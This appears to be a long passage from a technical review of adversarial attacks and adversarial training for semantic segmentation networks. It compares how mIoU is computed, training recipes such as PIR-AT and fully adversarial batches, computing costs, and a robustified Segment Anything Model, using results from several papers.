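The search needs only the pixel counts for each image and attack, so it takes very little compute compared with the attacks. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, it lowered the mIoU of the robustly initialised UPerNet with the tiny ConvNeXt backbone from 38.4% under the best single attack to 34.6%. Combining only the Jensen-Shannon and class-balanced losses gave 34.7%. At 4/255, the search did not lower mIoU below the 64.9% reached with the Jensen-Shannon loss alone. The search stops at a local optimum, which is another reason to treat a robust mIoU as an upper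 bound.

Halmosi and colleagues use a simpler rule, keeping whichever of their ten attack results has the lowest mIoU within each image. In the bird example, they would keep the result of attack A if bird is the only class that counts, even when attack B would lower the pooled score far more. A greedy search over the same ten results might therefore lower their class-wise figures further.

### Averaging by image

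Image-wise mIoU computes a score for each image and then averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{image}}=\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{k\in S_n}\frac{TP_{nk}}{TP_{nk}+FP_{nk}+FN_{nk}},$$

where $S_n$ is the set of classes that count for image $n$.

Take two images of 100,000 pixels each, one with a bird of 9,000 pixels and one with a bird of 1,000 pixels. Everything else is background. An attack leaves the large bird intact and makes the network label the small one as background. Pooled over both images, the bird class has an IoU of 9,000/10,000 = 0.9. Averaged by image, it has (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. With the background included, the scores are:

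| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.5% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 94.7% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.8% |

The attack has erased the smaller of the two birds, and only the last figure changes much. If it had erased the larger bird instead, the pooled IoU of the bird class would be 0.1, while the per-image average would still be 0.5.

The same effect appears on clean images. A UNet, one of the 15 networks that Wang and colleagues trained, had trouble with trucks close to the camera, which fill a large part of a Cityscapes image. Its pooled IoU for trucks was 65.6%, compared with 81.5% for DeepLabv3. When IoU was averaged over the images that contain a truck, the UNet scored 53.0% and DeepLabv3 scored 53.9%. A few very large trucks produced nearly all of the gap in pooled IoU. According to *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Cordts and colleagues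 pointed out this bias when they introduced Cityscapes, and they proposed an IoU that adjusts each pixel's weight to the size of its object.

### Classes that an image does not contain

Most images lack most classes. A class missing from both the labels and the prediction has an IoU of 0/0, so image-wise mIoU needs a rule for it. Halmosi and colleagues print their formula as an average over all classes in every image and do not state the rule, but judging by their scores, their program almost certainly leaves these classes out. Wang and colleagues found that an average PASCAL VOC image contains 11.6% of the 21 classes, or about 2.4. If missing classes scored zero, no network could exceed roughly 11.6%, yet ordinary networks score around 70% on clean images. If they scored one, the same networks could not fall to 0.00% under attack unless practically every predicted label map contained all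 21 classes.

A class that the network predicts in an image that has none of it is harder to score. Wang and colleagues also leave this class out, whereas an earlier definition by Csurka and colleagues gives it zero. Both choices have drawbacks under attack. Suppose a network labels a bird and its background perfectly except for one stray pixel of sofa. Scoring sofa as zero lowers the image's score from almost 100% to 67%. Leaving sofa out avoids that drop, but then an attack that makes the network predict a pedestrian on an empty road affects the score only through the road pixels that are mislabeled.

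### The size bias reported in 2024

Halmosi and colleagues found a wide gap between the two averages on the robustly initialised networks. The table gives their scores for the tiny UPerNet on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, with the weakest of the ten attacks in the middle column.

| Measure | Clean | Weakest attack | All ten combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.1% | 69.1% | 32.8% |
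| Image-wise mIoU | 74.1% | 20.0% | 13.2% |

Under the combined attack, the network keeps almost half of its class-wise mIoU but less than a fifth of its image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that it has learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. Their printed examples fit this, since the attacks delete small birds completely but damage a large bird less. In the other adversarially trained networks in their study that kept any robustness on PASCAL VOC, mIoU under attack is higher image-wise than class-wise. For instance, a PSPNet trained with PGD3-AT on fully adversarial batches has a robust mIoU of 5.4% class-wise and 11.4% image-wise.

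Erased objects cannot account for the middle column. The weakest attack changes the accuracy by 0.4 points but removes 54 points of image-wise mIoU. A network that erased every object by predicting "background" everywhere would get an IoU of about 0.74 for background and zero for the one or two other classes. Its image-wise mIoU would be roughly 30%, higher than the 20.0% that this network scores with 92.4% of its pixels right.

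The scoring method must account for part of the drop in image-wise mIoU. If classes predicted in images that lack them score zero, a few stray pixels from each of five or six such classes would lower a typical two-class image from 74% to 20%. The program may also have averaged the tiny network's attacked images differently from its clean ones. The small version of the UPerNet shows a similar drop, from 75.1% to 20.2%, under an attack that leaves 92.7% of its pixels correct. Compared with the weakest attack, the combined attack lowers the tiny network's image-wise mIoU by about a third and its class-wise mIoU by about half. A bias against small objects should lower image-wise mIoU more than class-wise mIoU.

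Comparing class-wise and image-wise mIoU is a poor test for size bias because the two averages also weight classes differently. Background appears in nearly every PASCAL VOC image. With an average of 2.4 classes per image, it makes up about two fifths of the image-wise score but only 1/21 of the class-wise score. Wang and colleagues therefore define a third average, which averages each class's IoU over the images that contain it and then averages the results over classes. For a network trained with plain cross-entropy on ADE20K, clean mIoU was 45.0% class-wise, 53.7% image-wise and 39.7% by the third method. The image-wise score was the highest, even though it gives small objects more weight than the pooled class-wise score does, because it also gives more weight to classes that occur in many images.

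It remains plausible that robust networks lose small objects first, and the bird examples support this. But the fall from 74.1% to 13.2% does not measure the size of the effect. The third average or robust IoU listed by object size would measure it better.

### What "background" is worth

On PASCAL VOC, a program that labels every pixel "background" keeps its accuracy of 74% under any attack. Its class-wise mIoU is 0.74/21, or 3.5%, because its IoU is 0.74 for background and zero for the other 20 classes. The table compares the networks that kept some robustness at 8/255 with this baseline, using scores from Halmosi and colleagues. The last two columns exclude pixels whose true label is background.

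| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Robust mIoU | Accuracy, foreground | mIoU, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "background" | 74% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PSPNet, PGD3-AT, all adversarial | 39.3% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD-AT, all adversarial | 46.2% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepLabv3, PGD3-AT, all adversarial | 46.2% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepLabv3, SegPGD-AT, all adversarial | 48.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
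| UPerNet (tiny), robust initialisation | 71.8% | 32.8% | 53.0% | 43.1% |
| UPerNet (small), robust initialisation | 70.6% | 32.7% | 55.5% | 43.8% |

Labelling every pixel with the same class is more accurate than every network in the table, including the two UPerNets. The UPerNets have more than nine times this baseline's mIoU, but the PSPNets and DeepLabv3s are only two to three points above it. A robust accuracy of 46% on PASCAL VOC is therefore very weak evidence that a network recognises objects, whereas a robust mIoU of 33% shows that the network still recognises many of them.

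Leaving out the background pixels removes the easy credit for labelling background correctly, but it also hides errors on those pixels. If an attack makes the network label the sky around a bird as bird, or part of an empty lawn as dog, the mislabelled pixels are all background and none of them count. This is probably why the class-wise mIoU of the ordinary tiny UPerNet on clean images rises from 72.5% to 80.6% when the background pixels are left out, even though its accuracy falls from 93.1% to 88.2%.

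The same network's image-wise mIoU, again on clean images, falls from 73.3% to 43.1% when only the foreground is scored. The size of the drop suggests that background still counts as a class and scores zero. In an image with one object, an IoU of 0.87 for the object would then be averaged with that zero to give 0.43. It is safest to ignore the foreground-only image-wise scores until someone confirms how the program computes them.

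Croce and colleagues count background as an ordinary class. To check whether this makes the network worse at its main task, they trained two UPerNets on clean ADE20K images, one with the 150 named classes and one with background as a 151st. Scored on the 150 classes, both had an mIoU of 43.8%, with accuracies of 80.4% and 80.2% respectively. When background was included in the scoring, the second network's mIoU fell to 41.1% and its accuracy to 75.5%. Background is a hard class on ADE20K, where it covers everything outside the 150 classes, so counting it lowers accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, counting it raises accuracy.

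An evaluation should attack all pixels and report mIoU both with and without the background class, because each score misses a type of damage that the other shows.

### Resizing, cropping and tiles

Two groups can test the same weights and publish different scores because they tile, crop or resize the images differently. Xu and colleagues average over overlapping tiles, as do Gu and colleagues. Croce and colleagues resize PASCAL VOC images to 512 by 512 pixels and attack the central 473 by 473, which leaves out the outer 15% of the area. Halmosi and colleagues attack the whole image after scaling one side to 512 pixels, but they describe it as the longer side in their main text and the shorter side in their supplement. A 4:3 photograph would have about 197,000 pixels if it were the longer side and 350,000 if it were the shorter.

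These choices change the clean mIoU of identical networks on PASCAL VOC:

| Network | In the original procedure | Whole image, no averaging |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| UPerNet (tiny), robust initialisation | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| UPerNet (small), robust initialisation | 76.6% | 73.5% |

Halmosi and colleagues report that they could reproduce the published values by following the original procedures, so the gaps come from differences in procedure. The DDC-AT network looks slightly better than the tiny UPerNet in the first column but is 4.6 points worse in the second. These shifts are larger than many of the gains papers report for new training methods.

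Robust scores also differ between papers. At 8/255, Croce and colleagues report a robust mIoU of 36.4% for the small UPerNet and 34.6% for the tiny one, which suggests that the larger backbone helps. Halmosi and colleagues measured 32.7% and 32.8%, respectively. The two groups also used different attacks and rules for combining them, so the image preparation may be only part of the reason. Whatever the cause, a two-point lead in one paper may not hold in another.

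Training and the attack both exclude the unlabelled "void" pixels in Cityscapes but include the background pixels in PASCAL VOC. At 70% accuracy, the correctly classified pixels are therefore mostly background on PASCAL VOC, but include no background on Cityscapes.

### Which measures to publish

*FSPGD* (2025), which introduces an attack that transfers between networks, still relies on mIoU alone and lists a clean and an adversarial score for each target. A fuller set of scores costs little, because every measure below uses the pixel counts of perturbations that the tester has already computed:

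- Pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU, with the scores of a constant answer beside them. On PASCAL VOC these are 74% and 3.5%.
- The same two scores without the background pixels, from an attack on all pixels.
- The mean IoU of each class over the images that contain it, averaged over classes, with the rule for classes that the network predicts in images without them.
- The spread over images. Wang and colleagues average the IoU of each class over its worst 10% of images, its worst 20% and so on up to all of them, and take the mean of the ten results. A much narrower cut-off is of no use under attack. On clean images of PASCAL Context, a relative of PASCAL VOC with more classes, all 15 of their networks already scored 0% on the worst 1%.
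- Clean scores from exactly the same procedure as the robust ones, with no tiles or mirrored copies on one side only.
- The image size, the crop, the treatment of unlabelled pixels, and the rule for combining attacks. For class-wise mIoU, that rule should be the greedy search.

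## Which training choices produce robustness, and what do they cost?

The networks that kept some accuracy under strong attacks all trained only on adversarial examples. The best ones also started from a robust backbone and trained against attacks with more steps and a smaller radius. Because these networks differ in several training choices from those that failed, the few experiments that change only one choice deserve the most weight.

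### The share of adversarial examples

Halmosi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of half-adversarial and fully adversarial batches. They trained each network twice with SegPGD at 8/255 and changed only the share of each batch that was adversarial. On Cityscapes, the half-adversarial PSPNet labelled 0.01% of pixels correctly under their ten attacks, and the fully adversarial one labelled 69.8% correctly. Clean mIoU fell from 59.7% to 31.2%. The same trade appears in all eight pairs they tested, given here as mIoU in per cent:

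| Network and training attack | Half, clean | Half, robust | All, clean | All, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, SegPGD | 59.7 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 20.3 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes, SegPGD | 59.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, PGD | 61.9 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes, PGD | 63.3 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 15.7 |
| PSPNet, VOC, SegPGD | 51.6 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 5.9 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC, SegPGD | 52.5 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 6.2 |
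| PSPNet, VOC, PGD | 66.7 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC, PGD | 63.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 5.7 |

The SegPGD rows are the cleaner comparison because one group trained both networks in each pair. In the PGD rows, Xu and colleagues released the half-adversarial networks, and Halmosi and colleagues copied their configuration to train the fully adversarial ones.

Halmosi and colleagues call the adversarial share of each batch the most decisive factor in training. The eight pairs support this, but they do not separate the share from the total number of adversarial examples. In a batch of 16 images, a half-adversarial network trains on eight adversarial examples and a fully adversarial network trains on 16, so over the same number of epochs the second trains on twice as many. Nobody has trained a half-adversarial network for twice as long to separate the two effects. Nor has anyone published results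 for shares between a half and one, a gap that Halmosi and colleagues say they lacked the resources to fill.

The loss of clean mIoU also depends on the attack used in training. In their earlier study, Halmosi and Jelasity trained three Cityscapes PSPNets on adversarial examples alone. The one trained with three steps of PGD had an mIoU of 42.5% on clean images and 10.1% under the most damaging of five attacks on each image. The one trained with three steps of CIRA+, which also attacks the backbone's features, scored 12 points higher on clean images (54.9%) and almost the same under attack (9.6%). With two steps of CIRA+, the clean score rose to 57.5% but the robust score dropped to 5.2%. Each network was trained only once, and none was tested with the ten-attack ensemble of 2024, but the results make it doubtful that fully adversarial training has to halve the clean score.

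### Starting from a robust backbone

The usual ImageNet backbone has no robustness to pass on. The ordinary tiny ConvNeXt that Croce and colleagues use classifies 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 0.0% at a radius of 4/255. They replaced it with an adversarially trained version of the same backbone, which reaches 72.7% and 49.5%. Their method, PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training), has three steps:

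1. Download a classifier that somebody has already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and keep its backbone.
2. Attach a decoder, the part that produces the label map, with random weights.
3. Train the network on adversarial examples only, computing them with PGD on ordinary cross-entropy at a radius of 4/255.

Robust ImageNet classifiers use a radius of 4/255. The decoder starts from random weights, so it has to learn both segmentation and robustness from the segmentation images.

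Croce and colleagues trained the same UPerNet on PASCAL VOC with each kind of backbone to measure the backbone's effect. They also varied the number of attack steps and epochs, and tested every network with SEA. Scores are in per cent.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, clean | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
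| Ordinary, 2 steps, 50 epochs | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust, 2 steps, 50 epochs | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary, 2 steps, 300 epochs | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary, 5 steps, 50 epochs | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust, 5 steps, 50 epochs | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
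| Ordinary, 5 steps, 300 epochs | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, replacing the ordinary backbone with a robust one raises accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. The ordinary backbone reaches 86.5% after 300 epochs, so the robust backbone gives nearly the same result in one-sixth as many epochs, at least on this dataset. With five attack steps, the network with a robust backbone and 50 epochs of training matches the one with an ordinary backbone and 300 epochs at 4/255 and 8/255, and is 4.4 points more accurate at 12/255.

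Croce and colleagues remark that 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. Dataset size may explain much of the difference between classification and segmentation. Fifty epochs on 8,498 PASCAL VOC images amount to about 425,000 training examples, a third of one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. A robust backbone has already been trained on many passes through ImageNet.

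### More attack steps

On PASCAL VOC, raising the number of attack steps in training from two to five improves accuracy slightly at the training radius and much more beyond it. With the robust backbone, accuracy rises from 86.7% to 88.6% at 4/255 and from 50.2% to 71.7% at 8/255. With the ordinary backbone and 50 epochs of training, the network is robust only when trained with five steps.

One likely reason two steps are too few is that they cannot move every colour value far enough. Croce and colleagues use a step size of 0.01, or about 2.6 colour levels, and let each value change by up to four levels in either direction. PGD normally starts from random noise, so a value can begin up to eight levels from the limit it should move to. Two steps cover 5.1 levels, so about a third of the values cannot reach that limit even if both steps go the right way. Five steps cover the whole distance and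 leave room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

On ADE20K, the number of steps matters at every radius:

| Network, backbone and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, clean | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary, 2 steps, 128 epochs | 73.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UPerNet, robust, 2 steps, 128 epochs | 72.0 | 45.9 | 5.9 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 |
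| UPerNet, robust, 5 steps, 32 epochs | 68.8 | 56.2 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| UPerNet, ordinary, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 68.0 | 52.2 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| UPerNet, robust, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 70.5 | 55.5 | 26.4 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| Segmenter, robust, 5 steps, 32 epochs | 68.1 | 55.5 | 34.2 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter, ordinary, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 67.7 | 49.0 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
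| Segmenter, robust, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 69.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 |

The ADE20K network in the first row trained on 2.6 million examples, about as many as the two-step PASCAL VOC network that trained for 300 epochs, but only the PASCAL VOC network became robust. The number of training examples therefore cannot fully explain the failures.

On ADE20K, the UPerNet and the Segmenter both get better robust scores from 32 epochs with a robust backbone than from 128 epochs with an ordinary one. Their clean mIoU is slightly lower, by 0.9 and 0.8 points respectively. Training the UPerNet with the robust backbone for 128 epochs instead of 32 raises its mIoU by 6.5 points on clean images and 3.5 points at 4/255, but lowers its accuracy at 8/255 from 30.6% to 26.4%. The extra epochs seem to fit the network more closely to the radius used in training.

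The best UPerNet still has a robust mIoU of only 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. A larger ConvNeXt backbone raises these scores slightly, to 17.9% and 5.4%. Croce and colleagues describe these as the first robust networks for ADE20K, to their knowledge, which is fair at 4/255 but generous at 8/255, where IoU is close to zero for most classes.

### Why did the earlier networks fail?

The DDC-AT networks and their baseline were trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Training used only three attack steps, started from ordinary backbones, and ran for 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC. Either the share of clean images or the weakness of the training could explain their lack of robustness.

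The two-step UPerNet with an accuracy of 2.6% at 4/255 shows that weak training is enough to cause the failure. It was trained only on perturbed images, yet its clean mIoU is 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for an ordinarily trained UPerNet. A network that trains this way without losing performance on clean images has probably learned to weaken the short training attack. The half-adversarial networks also combine a high clean score with no robustness.

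Weak training is only part of the explanation. Halmosi and colleagues' fully adversarial PSPNets and DeepLabv3s kept some robustness, even though they used the same three steps and the same kind of ordinary backbone as the half-adversarial ones. Their Cityscapes networks, trained for 400 epochs, kept much more of it than their PASCAL VOC networks, trained for 50. The datasets also differ in images and classes, but these results fit the view that both the share of adversarial examples and the amount of training matter.

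Halmosi and Jelasity offered further evidence that training on mixed batches makes a network obstruct attacks. On the two half-adversarial networks, ALMAProx never reached its target of 99% wrong pixels for a significant part of the Cityscapes images. It reached the target on the fully adversarial networks, although with large perturbations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the 2024 tests ALMAProx left on average only about 1% of pixels correct on the half-adversarial networks. Many of the failures may therefore have missed the target by a fraction of a percentage point.

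Several comparisons in the literature change too many things to help with this question. The table lists pixel accuracies at 8/255.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Differences in training |
|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT PSPNet and PIR-AT UPerNet, VOC | 0.0% and 71.7% | design, share, backbone weights, steps, radius |
| DDC-AT PSPNet and PIR-AT PSPNet, VOC | 0.0% and 50.6% | share, backbone weights, steps, radius |
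| Fully adversarial PGD3-AT PSPNet and PIR-AT PSPNet, VOC | 39.3% and 50.6% | backbone weights, steps, radius |
| Half and fully adversarial SegPGD-AT PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.0% and 69.8% | share, number of adversarial examples |
| Ordinary and robust backbone, five-step UPerNet, VOC | 65.3% and 71.7% | backbone weights |

The first row gives the main result of Croce and colleagues, but it doesn't show the cause. The PSPNets in the second and third rows at least share a design. With PIR-AT, the PSPNet has an mIoU of 68.9% on clean images and 47.7% at 4/255, so a ResNet-50, the older backbone in all these PSPNets, can support a network that is both accurate and robust. The fully adversarial PSPNet of Halmosi and colleagues has only 24.3% on clean images. They trained it at twice the radius, with fewer steps and from an ordinary backbone, and no experiment shows which of these differences lowered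 its accuracy.

Croce and colleagues also compare their UPerNet with the PSPNet that Gu and colleagues trained with seven-step SegPGD-AT, and report a lead of at least 17.6 points of mIoU at 8/255. It is unknown how much of that lead comes from the network design. Their own PSPNet reaches 11.2%, compared with a published 17.0% for SegPGD-AT, but the 17.0% was measured with a much weaker attack than SEA.

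The networks also differ in their backbones, which complicates the comparison. Croce's supplement lists ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 as 35.0% for the robust ResNet-50, 44.4% for the Segmenter's small Vision Transformer and 49.5% for the tiny ConvNeXt used in the UPerNet. On PASCAL VOC, the network with the more robust backbone is also more robust at segmentation. On ADE20K at 8/255, however, the Segmenter keeps 33.3% of pixels correct and the UPerNet 26.4%, even though the Segmenter is smaller (26 million parameters against 60 million). Choosing the backbone with the best ImageNet score is therefore reasonable, but it won't always give the most robust segmentation network.

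On current evidence, the safest recipe is to train on fully adversarial batches, with five attack steps and a robust backbone. Nobody has combined half-adversarial batches with five steps and a robust backbone, so it is unclear whether every part of the recipe is necessary. Croce and colleagues did not train a network on Cityscapes, so the recipe is untested on street scenes.

### The price in clean accuracy

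Training for robustness lowers mIoU on clean images by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Each row below compares networks that the same group scored by the same procedure.

| Network, dataset and adversarial training | Ordinary, clean mIoU | Robust, clean mIoU | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet (tiny), VOC, PIR-AT, cropped images | 77.2% | 75.2% | 2.0 |
| UPerNet (tiny), VOC, PIR-AT, whole images | 72.5% | 72.1% | 0.4 |
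| UPerNet (small), VOC, PIR-AT, whole images | 75.4% | 73.5% | 1.9 |
| UPerNet (tiny), ADE20K, PIR-AT | 41.1% | 31.7% | 9.4 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, fully adversarial SegPGD-AT | 66.3% | 31.2% | 35.1 |
| PSPNet, VOC, fully adversarial PGD3-AT | 68.9% | 24.3% | 44.6 |

On PASCAL VOC, PIR-AT reduces clean performance only slightly by any of these measurements. On ADE20K, the UPerNet loses almost a quarter of its clean mIoU and five points of pixel accuracy. Part of that loss may come from stopping training too early, since going from 32 to 128 epochs raised the clean score by 6.5 points and Croce and colleagues did not train for longer. The rest may reflect the larger number of classes, because a network with 151 classes has more similar ones to confuse when it has to ignore fine detail, but no experiment tests this explanation.

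The fully adversarial ResNet-50 networks lose far more clean accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, the PSPNet trained with PGD correctly labels 40.6% of foreground pixels on clean images, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary PSPNet.

Training with more attack steps usually raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With a robust backbone on ADE20K, going from two steps to five lowers clean mIoU from 34.7% to 31.7% and raises accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 5.9% to 26.4%. More epochs or a better starting point can raise both scores. On PASCAL VOC with five steps and an ordinary backbone, going from 50 epochs to 300 raises clean mIoU from 73.1% to 75.5% and robust mIoU at 4/255 from 59.0% to 64.8%. Starting from the robust backbone produces nearly the same two gains in 50 epochs. A low clean score after adversarial training can therefore result from too little training as well as from a tradeoff with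 robustness.

### Should a cheap robust network be doubted?

Halmosi and Jelasity proposed a rule of thumb that a network with high clean accuracy is less likely to be truly robust. They based it on their own six networks and on image classification, where researchers have long observed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT had combined near-normal clean scores with apparent robustness, and suspicion of these results led to the 2024 re-evaluation. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, present their networks' small loss of clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC as an advantage of PIR-AT over typical adversarial training.

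A clean mIoU close to that of ordinary training is often a sign that a network is not robust. Every DDC-AT network and every released half-adversarial baseline had a clean mIoU within six points of ordinary training, and none was robust at 8/255. The failed two-step UPerNet also fits this pattern. But the PIR-AT UPerNets are within two points of ordinary training, and they still classified about 71% of pixels correctly at 8/255 under two separate attack ensembles.

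Halmosi and colleagues reply that the image-wise mIoU of these networks falls steeply under attack, but that score depends too much on how absent classes are treated to settle whether the networks are robust. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* takes a middle position and concludes that a significant gap to reliability remains. A robust mIoU of 34.6%, compared with a clean mIoU of 75.2%, supports this conclusion.

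Robustness does not by definition require worse performance on clean images. If a perturbation of eight levels never changes what a human viewer sees in an image, the same labels are correct for both versions, and a single network could in principle predict them for both. Current training methods do not achieve this, and even PIR-AT loses accuracy on clean ADE20K images. High clean and robust scores together are therefore a reason to test the network with stronger attacks, but only the outcome of those attacks can justify rejecting the scores.

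### The computing bill

With k attack steps, each image takes k + 1 gradient computations per epoch. The table lists the total for a whole run, which is k + 1 times the number of images times the number of epochs. The last two columns show robust mIoU at 4/255.

| Dataset, steps and epochs | Gradient computations | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 2 steps, 50 epochs | 1.3 million | 0.1% | 60.8% |
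| VOC, 5 steps, 50 epochs | 2.5 million | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| VOC, 2 steps, 300 epochs | 7.6 million | 59.6% | not trained |
| VOC, 5 steps, 300 epochs | 15.3 million | 64.8% | not trained |
| ADE20K, 5 steps, 32 epochs | 3.9 million | not trained | 13.7% |
| ADE20K, 2 steps, 128 epochs | 7.8 million | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| ADE20K, 5 steps, 128 epochs | 15.5 million | 12.8% | 17.2% |

Ordinary training for 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC takes 0.4 million computations. The claim that PIR-AT reduces training computation by up to a factor of six is based on comparing runs of 50 and 300 epochs, and the robust scores support it. On ADE20K, PIR-AT reduces computation by a factor of four, again with slightly lower clean mIoU.

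These figures leave out the adversarial training of the backbone. For the small ConvNeXt, that took 50 epochs on ImageNet with two attack steps, or about 190 million gradient computations on images of roughly 224 by 224 pixels. If computation grows in proportion to image area, this is equivalent to 43 million gradient computations on the 473 by 473 PASCAL VOC crops, about 17 times as many as in the five-step run that builds on this backbone. The robust tiny ConvNeXt took even more computation because it trained for 300 epochs. Most users can skip this training because such backbones are free to download and one can serve many segmentation networks. Users can't skip it if they need a backbone that nobody has yet made robust, for example at a higher resolution. Croce and colleagues had this problem with the Segmenter, whose designers mostly used backbones trained on 384-pixel images, a size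 for which no robust version existed.

Making the whole batch adversarial adds less computation. For 16 images and three attack steps, an efficient program needs 40 gradient computations when half the batch is adversarial and 64 when all of it is, a factor of 1.6. The half-adversarial baseline of Xu and colleagues perturbs every image, so it already uses as much computation as a fully adversarial batch.

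### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest results come from training objectives that include clean images. In January 2026, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* reported moderately lower accuracy on clean images and higher accuracy under attack. Its PSPNet for PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 72.8% after ordinary training, 69.5% after EroSeg-AT with three steps and 63.3% with seven. Under 20 steps of PGD, the three-step version scores 18.5% and the seven-step version 21.9%.

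PGD scores of this size have proved misleading before. The DDC-AT PSPNet scored 19.0% in a similar test, but attack ensembles reduced that to zero. It is also unclear how much weight EroSeg-AT gives to clean images. Its objective adds the loss on the clean image to λ times the loss on the perturbed one, but the paper also uses λ for the weight of foreground pixels and gives only one value, 0.7. If 0.7 applies to both, the clean loss counts for more than the adversarial one. Given the evidence on adversarial share, a network trained with that weighting needs testing with an ensemble attack before anyone relies on it.

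*FSPGD*, from 2025, proposes an attack that disrupts the network's features, chiefly so that perturbations transfer between networks. The paper also trains on these perturbations and reports competitive or better mIoU on PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 backbones. It attributes this to disrupted features giving the network harder and more varied examples than an attack on the output alone. This is plausible given the CIRA+ results on Cityscapes, where another attack on features gave a better balance of clean and robust scores. Both ensemble re-evaluations predate FSPGD training, so its robustness has not yet been tested that way.

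Training without any adversarial examples would take the least compute. Hamscher and colleagues trained networks this way on street scenes with repainted textures and tested them with a single-step attack. Their SegFormers dropped to about 80% of their clean accuracy, then lost hardly any more as the perturbation radius grew. When the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, accuracy even rose with the radius. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because every perturbation allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one. The attack must therefore have missed damaging perturbations, which makes it a weak test of whether repainting textures produces robustness. Hamscher and colleagues themselves suspect that it overshot.

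### Robust SAM

Adversarial training of a very large network takes a lot of computation, and it can destroy abilities that the network learned from data the trainer does not have. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by training only 512 of the about 94 million parameters in the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network from Meta. A user marks an object with a point or a box, and SAM returns the object's outline without naming its class.

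Their attack targets features that matter for both point and box prompts. It sets one channel of the encoder's output to zero at a time and records how much the predicted mask changes. It then takes the five most influential channels for each prompt type and keeps those on both lists. Over 20 steps, it alters the image to push these channels toward the negative of their normal values. The update formula as printed would push them the other way, presumably because of a sign error. The radius is 16/255, twice the usual one.

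For the defence, Long and colleagues take the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder, which hold about 600,000 weights, and factor the weight matrix $W$ by singular value decomposition:

$$W = UPV^{\top} = \sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term links one fixed input pattern to one fixed output pattern, and the singular value $p_i$ sets the strength of the link. Training changes only these strengths, so the layer can amplify or suppress the patterns it already has but cannot learn new ones. This limits the damage to its original abilities. The training examples are attacked PASCAL VOC images, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted mask and a target built from the correct mask.

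The scores are mIoU for single-object masks, so they are not comparable with mIoU over classes. COCO is another collection of everyday photographs, and SA-1B is the dataset SAM originally trained on.

| Test | Original SAM | Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, point-prompt attack | 29.5% | 50.8% |
| VOC, box-prompt attack | 16.9% | 39.5% |
| VOC, cross-prompt attack | 6.4% | 35.0% |
| COCO, cross-prompt attack | 5.9% | 29.6% |
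| SA-1B, cross-prompt attack | 8.1% | 36.0% |
| VOC, clean, box prompts | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| COCO, clean, box prompts | 78.8% | 64.2% |
| SA-1B, clean, box prompts | 94.0% | 74.0% |
| VOC, clean, point prompts | 53.5% | 71.3% |
| COCO, clean, point prompts | 38.1% | 54.8% |
| SA-1B, clean, point prompts | 32.0% | 28.7% |

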